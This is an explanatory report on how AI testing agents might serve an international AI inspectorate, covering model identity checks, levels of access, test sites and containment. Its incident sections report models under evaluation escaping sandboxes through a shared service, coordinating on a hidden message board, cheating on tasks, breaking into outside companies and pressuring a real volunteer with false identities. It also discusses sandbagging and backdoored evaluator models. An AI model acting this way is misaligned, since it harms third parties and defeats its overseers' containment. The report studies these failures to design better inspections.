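# Using AI agents to test declared AI models for an international inspectorate

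## Who would inspect AI models, and why automate the testing

An international AI inspectorate would test the most capable AI models on behalf of the states party to an agreement, its member states. No such body exists, but in September 2026 more than twenty political leaders asked United Nations members to explore creating one, and specialists in arms control and computer security have started to work out how inspections might run. One option is to give most of the testing to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps without a person directing each one. A small human staff would then choose the tools, review the results and take responsibility for the findings. The evidence on whether this could work is indirect and comes from proposals on paper, national institutes that test models with the developers' consent, and the older agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical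 sites.

### Evaluations, declarations and testing agents

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, under conditions that the tester controls. In the simplest kind, the tester gives the model a fixed list of questions and counts the correct answers. Tests for dangerous skills can be far more elaborate. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British government's science department, published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, completed the test in just over five hours with no human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and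 a model completed it the first time it was used.

Such a result depends on both the target model, which is the model under test, and the harness, which is the software around it during the test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. Where an answer is not plainly right or wrong, the tester may use another AI model, a judge model, to score it. The result also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to make the model show the most it can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tester supplied poor tools or allowed too few attempts, or that the model or its developer held back on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. The British institute described its own December findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It had also removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting an attack, and no human defenders watched the network, so the five-hour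 figure is not a forecast of how a defended company would fare.

A declared model is one that a state or a developer has reported to the inspectorate under the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such declarations might work. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed. Any organisation that owns or uses AI computing on a large scale (thousands of high-end chips over several months) would report what computing it owns and how it was used. The report on use would include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the data and the training code. Special hardware would let the inspectorate run checks on this material without being able to copy it.

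The inspectorate would then have to establish that the declared computing produced the declared model, that the model has the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Testing a declared model settles only the second of these. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wanted to cheat would target the check it was most likely to evade. Even excellent tests of declared models are therefore of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

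Suppose the inspectorate wants to know whether a target model can break into a protected network. A fixed test gives the model the task and records a failure. A skilled human tester reads the log, sees that the model misread the output of a scanning tool, supplies a better tool and tries again. If the model then succeeds, the first failure was caused by the tool and not by a lack of ability. A testing agent is an AI system that works in the same way. It plans and runs tests, and uses the results to choose later ones. The inspectorate can run many copies of the agent at once, which it cannot do with a human expert. But the agent runs on an AI model of its own, the evaluator model, and the inspectorate has to know that model's faults before it can trust the agent's findings.

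### Hard-coded tests, human auditors, AI auditors

Baker and colleagues compare three ways of running the technical tests in an international agreement. They offer reasoning here, and no experiments.

A hard-coded test is software whose programmers specify the whole analysis in advance. Both sides can read it before it runs, and it can report as little as a pass or a fail. However, the programmers have to anticipate the many forms in which a developer might present its model, data and code, although agreed formatting rules would help. They also cannot follow up on unexpected results. Baker and colleagues still assume hard-coded tests when working through their technical mechanisms, as the cautious case in which neither human nor AI auditors are available. Auditors of either kind could run the same protocols later.

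Human auditors can follow up a surprise by using intermediate findings to design the next test. But these findings also make auditors hard to admit, because they contain information about the model that the auditors will still know when they leave. Baker and colleagues describe a range of possible access. An auditor might receive only a yes or no on compliance, unlimited intermediate results, or a fixed allowance of results, enough to identify the part of a declaration that deserves a closer look. Under the strictest arrangements, the parties could physically isolate auditors who volunteer for the work.

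Testing agents, also called AI auditors, adapt as humans do, and the inspectorate can wipe confidential information from their memory afterwards. However, Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear when agents will be capable and reliable enough for the job, and that deploying them raises logistical and cybersecurity problems.

Some of this has changed since they wrote in 2025. The British institute reported in December 2026 that the two OpenAI models it tested had conducted original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. That weakens the doubt about raw capability, at least in computer security, but does much less to resolve the doubt about reliability. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, whereas an inspector's finding has to hold up when somebody else repeats the test, and has to be right whether it clears a model or accuses a state.

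The cybersecurity worry seems to have grown. OpenAI disclosed that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another American developer, reported that systems under evaluation had reached outside systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update observed in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that these incidents all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Using agents for an inspection would put two capable systems, the tester and the tested, in one facility.

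Being able to wipe an agent's memory is an advantage, but an inspectorate that accuses a state of a breach needs a record of how it reached the finding, and that record survives the wipe. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on what the record may contain. The inspected state, meaning the member state with jurisdiction over the target model, would also want some way to confirm that the memory had been wiped.

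### Who does the inspecting: the arms-control record

Whether people or AI agents run the tests, either another state or a neutral third party has to send them. Baker and colleagues note that a state may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith and not try to steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. States have faced this choice many times in arms control.

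Two teams at a research sprint in April 2026 studied a dataset from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It covers 99 verification mechanisms (individual provisions for checking compliance) from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. Some mechanisms are party-on-party, meaning that states inspect each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Other mechanisms rely on an institution, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which fields about a hundred international civil servants as inspectors.

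The number of parties to a treaty is a strong predictor of its inspection arrangement. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms were party-on-party. Among multilateral mechanisms, 53 per cent were party-on-party, 26 per cent used bodies created by the treaty itself, and 21 per cent used existing outside bodies. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, report that institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of multilateral mechanisms, roughly ten times the 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, whereas two states can manage inspecting each other, and to the fact that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

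Institutions also matter most when relations between states are worst. Chennery and colleagues count 13 challenge verifications in the dataset, which are triggered by a suspicion of cheating. Institutional bodies conduct 9 of them, although they account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. The sample is small, and the dataset shows which arrangements states chose, not how well they worked. Still, it suggests fairly clearly that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably send each side's own inspectors to the other, whereas an agreement among many states would probably need an inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin with direct oversight of laboratories while they prepare for the international body.

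Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the comparison with arms control is weak on staffing. Inspectors at the OPCW and at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so even the smallest gap is nearly fourfold. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with few private employers competing for them, whereas the AI industry would want to hire AI inspectors. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and it already loses experienced people as a result.

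AI also changes faster than chemical weapons do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical-weapons protocols of 1997 largely hold in 2026 because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. They put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so AI inspection protocols would need continuous revision. At that rate, an inspector who served a full seven years would see between three and fourteen cycles.

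Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of such things as power use and chip exports, and would inspect sites when something looks wrong. They do not propose AI testing agents, so the case for automated testing is an inference from their figures. A body that cannot hire or keep enough experts, and whose tests become outdated within a year or two, might let software do most of the work.

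Pay is the weaker part of that inference. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with drawing top technical talent into government on salaries below the private sector's. A group of large states could also afford to close much of the pay gap, since fifty engineers at a million dollars each would cost $50 million a year. Speed is harder to achieve with money. Zero Energy took five months to prepare, almost as long as the shortest capability cycle in the Uppsala estimate, and two models have already completed it. If agents could draft and revise tests in days, an inspectorate might keep pace. Salary figures are not evidence that agents can do this to a standard an accused state would accept.

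### The leaders' call and its sequel

Political demand for an inspectorate became concrete on 21 September 2026, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most advanced ones at any given time. At the launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the president of South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, 2026), which remains open to new signatories.

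The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call is not binding and does not create an agency, name thresholds or set up compulsory tests. Governments would have to negotiate all of these.

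Two days later, the heads of two leading developers spoke to the UN Security Council in similar terms. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities.

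Leaders made more appeals for international action on AI risks in the autumn, but states reached no agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, with what The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* calls "independent, credible oversight". HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. His term ends in December, so a successor will take over the work. France has backed a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that companies should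 have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and said he hoped for a global agreement. The UN General Assembly has an informal meeting on AI scheduled for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027.

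### Testing by consent

For now, testing is voluntary. The British institute tests models before release under agreements with the developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, notes that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works the same way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Developers also choose their own testers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that their staff can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data where an assessment needs them, but OpenAI decides who gets such deep access.

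Events in September 2026 showed how quickly developers' consent to testing can lapse. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the British institute had not tested it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 22 September the two companies launched further models, and Politico then reported that the White House had asked both to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own review. A US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company had confirmed the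 report to ITPro when the article was published.

The block, if it was a full one, was short. On 11 October Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express added that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

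The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and Britain would need new legislation to give it that power. Even then, the power would be limited when the developer and its computers are in another country whose government objects. Better testing tools, automated or not, would not remove these limits, but an international agreement could if it obliged the inspected state to allow the testing.

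### Whether a nuclear agency is the right model

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Accascina makes the fullest case for the comparison. The IAEA, founded in 1957, works inside the facilities where states handle nuclear material, and it gives countries with no nuclear industry an assurance that none of them could have obtained alone. Two governments now get similar assurance about AI from their own testing institutes, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without it.

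The main objection is that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the example of sarin, which has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. A cluster of AI chips, however, can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. Some older inspection procedures never required this kind of judgement, which is one reason the researchers would not give the job to the IAEA. They would model the new organisation on the OPCW, and its monitoring on the body that monitors for nuclear tests through a network of 337 facilities.

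Much of the analogy can still be defended, because the IAEA's procedure does not depend on the physics of uranium. States declare what they have, inspectors check that the declarations are correct and complete, and the agency refers apparent breaches to governments for enforcement. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework when designing their own. But nobody has a detector for dangerous capabilities. The nearest substitute is model evaluations, whose results depend on the harness and elicitation used, as the British results illustrate. The comparison therefore supports an institution broadly like the IAEA, but provides almost no evidence about whether its measurements could be trusted.

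Other critics object to the timetable. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws under threat of prison terms or fines in the billions. Accascina responds to those who call an agency politically impossible by arguing that nuclear safeguards looked just as unlikely in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held most of the capability, and that the IAEA was operating four years later.

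That precedent is more encouraging about founding an agency than about whom it could inspect. Inspections under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models. Accascina concedes that neither country shows much interest in opening its laboratories. He suggests that the UN start with a small evaluation unit, using staff and computing it already has, and invite the laboratories to extend to it the voluntary agreements they honour in Britain and the United States. Such a unit could start work without a treaty, but it would depend on the same consent that the British institute reportedly lost for 17 days.

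## Receiving the declared model and containing the test

An inspectorate must first confirm that the model it receives is the one the inspected state declared, because a state with something to hide could hand over a weaker version. It then needs a test site that both sides accept and a way to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Researchers have largely solved the identity check in theory, but not on hardware that rival states would trust. Containment failed in practice in 2026 at several of the world's best-equipped testers.

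Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set three criteria for testing another country's models. The test must be authentic, meaning that the model tested is the model of interest. It must be secure, so that the developer keeps its weights secret and the tester keeps its questions secret. It must also be effective, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure. They regard the first two criteria as fairly narrow technical problems and the third as a long scientific project. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt or limit AI development.

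### Proving that it is the same model

The identity check relies on a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one page of text or a trillion weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An inspectorate can therefore keep a model's hash without holding the model.

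When the state declares the model, it would deposit a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them. On the day of the test, a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code on hidden data) loads the weights and code and computes the hash again. The chip signs the result with a private key that is supposed never to leave it, and the inspectorate checks the signature with the matching public key. If the new hash matches the deposited one, the declared model is in the machine and the tests can begin. The servers that run the model for its ordinary users also produce signed hashes, which the inspectorate compares with the deposited one. To check that the model came from its declared training, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training and comparing the hash at the end with that of the model in use.

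A matching hash is strong evidence, but only about the files that were hashed. A state that hashed the weights but not the harness (the prompts and tools used with the model) could deploy the tested model in a much better harness. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, proposes that states also commit to the harness and to every saved version of the model.

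A mismatch is harder to interpret, because honest developers also change their models. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A copy compressed to run more cheaply also has a different hash. They propose a cryptographically secured audit trail, a history of changes that could show that the released model descends from the tested one with only small alterations. However, even a small alteration, such as a little extra training, may be enough to remove a model's refusals, so the parties would have to agree which changes require a new test.

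A mismatch can also have an innocent technical cause, such as Cankaya's example of a cosmic ray flipping one bit of memory. He argues that the check deters nobody if a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that false alarms will destroy the agreement if the inspectorate treats every mismatch as a breach. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

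Without special hardware, the inspectorate could repeat some of its tests through the model's public interface and see whether the scores are similar. This check is much weaker, because two different models can score alike and a state that recognised the inspectorate's queries could send them to a different model.

### The hardware, in 2024 and since

When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked on only one chip at a time, but the largest models need many. Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, which is a serious gap here because the inspected state owns the building and can take a chip to a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof of identity across training, testing and deployment was one to four years away, and warned that unfixable flaws in existing chips could add several years.

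In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a test of one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models inside protected chips. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions. Google's partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which has also piloted confidential testing with the British institute and Anthropic. The Google pilot shows that a developer will put a commercial model through such a test. But Flash Lite is Google's line of small, cheap models, so the pilot is poor evidence about the largest ones. Google also supplied the cloud service on which the test ran. The pilot's main purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into later training, and it did not have to withstand a hostile government.

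MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 report, which describes the situation in 2026, still warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. Cankaya also doubts that rival states would trust any commercial vendor to resist foreign governments or its own. Instead, simple devices on the data centre's cables would record what the chips did and give the inspectorate only signed hashes of the records. The inspectorate would later pick a random sample, and the state would have to enter the full records for that sample into a sealed evaluation room that releases only an agreed answer. Each side would use its own hardware for the checks it depends on, and the two would compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

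The design needs no new chips, but it does need guards, cameras and regular physical inspection. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. It is still a proposal, which he published partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. For the next few years, proving a model's identity to a rival would probably depend on people watching the machines as well as on cryptography.

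### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

Identity settles which model the inspectorate is testing. How much it can learn depends on what it may do with the model.

| Access | What the tester can do | What a result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would | The product can do at least this much | A filter or a refusal may hide a skill |
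| Safeguards removed | Repeat the tests without filters, or on a version trained not to refuse | The underlying model can do at least this much | The model may hold back, or need better tools |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the task and test it again | An estimate of what somebody with the weights could achieve | Better training might bring out more |
| Internals | Examine the weights and the model's internal activity as it works | Some evidence on whether the model is holding back | Methods for reading this evidence are still immature |

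A success is informative at any level of access. If a model breaks into a test network while testers are using it only through its public interface, the inspectorate can report that capability without further access. Failures are harder to interpret, because an inspectorate that wants to clear a model has to rule out other explanations for a low score. Scher and Thiergart think that effective tests may need fine-tuning or access to the model's internals, and that it may be impossible to prove that a tester has drawn out all the capabilities of a sufficiently advanced model.

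"Safeguards removed" can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. The company sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions that also lack this training. An agreement would have to specify which version is required.

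States will resist the deeper levels of access, since a foreign inspector who can fine-tune a model can learn a lot about it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to run experiments on the weights and report only a result that reveals no sensitive information. The bot resembles the testing agent described earlier but can also retrain the target model. In 2024 they estimated that it was one to four years away, provided such systems become competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

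### Where the test takes place

Testing on the developer's premises is the easiest to arrange, because the weights stay where they are. There is a recent example, although it was an investigation after an accident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for the evaluator METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes.

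Six days were enough to produce a 91-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the examination to the period from 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own timeline, the agents had started leaving each other messages in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. If an inspectorate let its host choose the period it could examine, its report could be accurate and still miss the beginning and end of an incident.

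Another possibility is a mutually trusted data centre, which every party considers secure enough for its secrets. Inspectors there could have deep access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and say it may be difficult to confirm that the right model has arrived.

The inspectorate could also build its own site. That would give it the most control over the test, but countries would have to send their weights there, and a building that held several countries' best models would be a major target for intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for the security needed. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report, describes protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. A new international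 body would have to reach that level before a major power would consider sending its weights.

Cankaya's sealed room is a possible compromise. It would be inside the inspected state's data centre, both sides would guard it, and no confidential data would leave the building. Rival states would probably find this easier to accept than the alternatives. The inspectorate would still have to get its own equipment in, and a leak from the room would put the target model straight into the developer's network.

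### How models under test reached real systems in 2026

The year's worst incident began in OpenAI's own network. During training and cybersecurity tests, OpenAI had blocked many of its agents from reaching the internet or one another. They ran in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which had a limited internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this service to exchange messages and get out of their sandboxes.

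The first message dates from 12 May and the first unintended internet access from 26 May. A team inside OpenAI noticed signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. Security staff rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

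According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The design of the test contributed to the agents' attack on another company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. The attack did not improve their scores.

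This matters for running many testing agents at once, because copies that can write to any shared service may not stay separate. OpenAI also found that agents took on goals from messages left by others. A target model that could leave messages for the inspectorate's testing agent might influence its own inspection.

Another group of incidents occurred because Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, mistakenly ran cybersecurity exercises in environments with live internet access. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked every route to the internet or watched the logs as the tests ran. One model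 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

When Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company during testing, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing contractor, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular told Semafor that none of these incidents was an escape or a sophisticated attack. In September, Google confirmed a newspaper report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during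 testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had not announced this because it believed its safety checks had worked.

One contractor's mistake therefore affected four developers. An inspectorate would face a similar risk because it would use much the same test environment in every inspected state, and a fault in that environment would be repeated in each one.

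The British institute (AISI) also had an incident, but it had given its agents internet access deliberately. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

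This activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself. Some task instructions were faulty and made the challenge seem impossible without going outside its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

Some models did stop on their own. Google reports that Gemini stopped in each of its three cases. The newest of Anthropic's three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not an experiment. AISI draws the safer lesson that "good containment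 should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

All this makes the choice of access harder. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and OpenAI's technical report reaches a similar conclusion about its production safeguards. Testers had turned off or reduced these protections to find out what the models could do. An inspectorate would have the same reason to remove them, so its containment would have to block what the safeguards normally block.

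### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, published an open letter on containment. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They want such models to be air-gapped at first, meaning run on computers with no connection to outside networks. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) adds that reporting incidents would be compulsory, that the reports would later become public, and that the signatories want common rules for tests that need a connection.

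The proposed body would oversee testers, and the inspectorate, as a tester itself, would presumably have to report its own failures. The register looks like the more urgent half of the proposal. METR has counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Gemini case stayed private for about four months. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compares the idea to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. He told Australia's ABC that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

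Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of existential risk. The letter partly supports his view of the cause, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. That fairly describes an internet connection that nobody checked, but it does not fully cover the OpenAI case, in which the models found and used previously unknown flaws. The best argument for having no connection at all is that careful configuration would not have been enough in that case.

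### What an air gap makes untestable

An air gap limits what a test can measure. The British institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. An inspectorate can stock a sealed site with copies of common software, but it has to guess in advance which tools the model will need, so a low score may reflect a missing tool. A sealed test also cannot measure how well a model finds and uses fresh information online, or how it performs with the search engines and other remote services that its customers use. The inspectorate would therefore be testing authenticated weights in a different harness from the one the state deploys.

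A sealed test also cannot measure how a model behaves towards real people. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people during a test, and it saw this only because the connection was open. A sealed test can use actors or simulated targets, but the model may treat them as part of a game, as several models in the Anthropic cases treated real systems. A model's behaviour in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the consequences were real.

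The air gap also applies to the inspectorate's tools. A testing agent usually connects over the internet to an evaluator model hosted on its developer's servers. Behind an air gap, the evaluator model's weights have to be in the room, so a second developer's secrets would be on the inspected state's territory.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges (the simulated networks on which it tests models). An inspectorate could similarly run every test in a sealed environment first, then open a narrow, monitored internet connection for the few questions that require it. It would have to report which results came from sealed tests and which from connected ones.

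### Starting and stopping a test

No inspectorate has a procedure for this yet. The list below combines Scher and Thiergart's criteria with the failures of 2026 and the remedies the testers adopted afterwards.

Before the test starts:

- Compare the signed hash of the weights, code and harness with the declaration, and have both sides sign the result.
- Record the level of access, and which safeguards are off and why.
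- Have somebody who did not build the environment try every route out of it, including routes through shared services.
- Make sure that copies of the target model cannot leave messages for one another or for the testing agent.
- Tell the target model truthfully which systems are in scope and whether it has internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution within the rules, and give the model a way to report that it is stuck.
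- Put live monitoring in place that can block an action, with a named person on duty who can stop the test without asking permission.

Stop the test if the target model contacts anything outside the agreed systems, if copies communicate without authorisation, if the model tampers with the scoring or monitoring, or if the monitoring fails. Then:

- Stop every copy, not only the one that raised the alarm, and isolate the machines.
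- Preserve the logs before anybody repairs anything.
- Tell the inspected state and any outsiders affected. The agreement should already say who is liable for damage.
- Search earlier runs for the same behaviour, as Anthropic and AISI did.
- Restart only when somebody outside the testing team has established what happened and whether the containment still holds. In July OpenAI fixed known weaknesses in the shared service and resumed its tests before it understood what the message board and the unintended internet access meant for containment.

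The inspected state would also need the power to stop a test, since its networks are the ones at risk. It could misuse that power to interrupt a test that was going badly. The agreement should therefore count a stopped test as incomplete, not as a pass, and set a date by which it must resume.

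## Choosing the AI model that acts as evaluator

Every testing agent runs on an evaluator model that some company or government trained, and an inspected state will want to know who trained it. Beijing might suspect that an American evaluator would exaggerate the danger of a Chinese target model or pass on information about it, and that it would understate the danger of an American one. Understated danger is harder to catch, because a state that is falsely accused will contest the finding and demand a retest, while a false clearance benefits the inspected state, and the other member states may never see the evidence.

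The evaluator's maker could have trained hidden behaviour into it. The evaluator could favour related models, or leak information it obtains during the inspection. Its supplier, or the supplier's government, could also withdraw it. Some ways of reducing one of these risks increase another, so no candidate is best on all four.

### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator with a backdoor might mark answers correctly for months and then pass any target model whose answers contained a certain phrase. The evaluator's maker could train in a backdoor on its own initiative or on a government's orders, and an intruder could add one by tampering with the training data.

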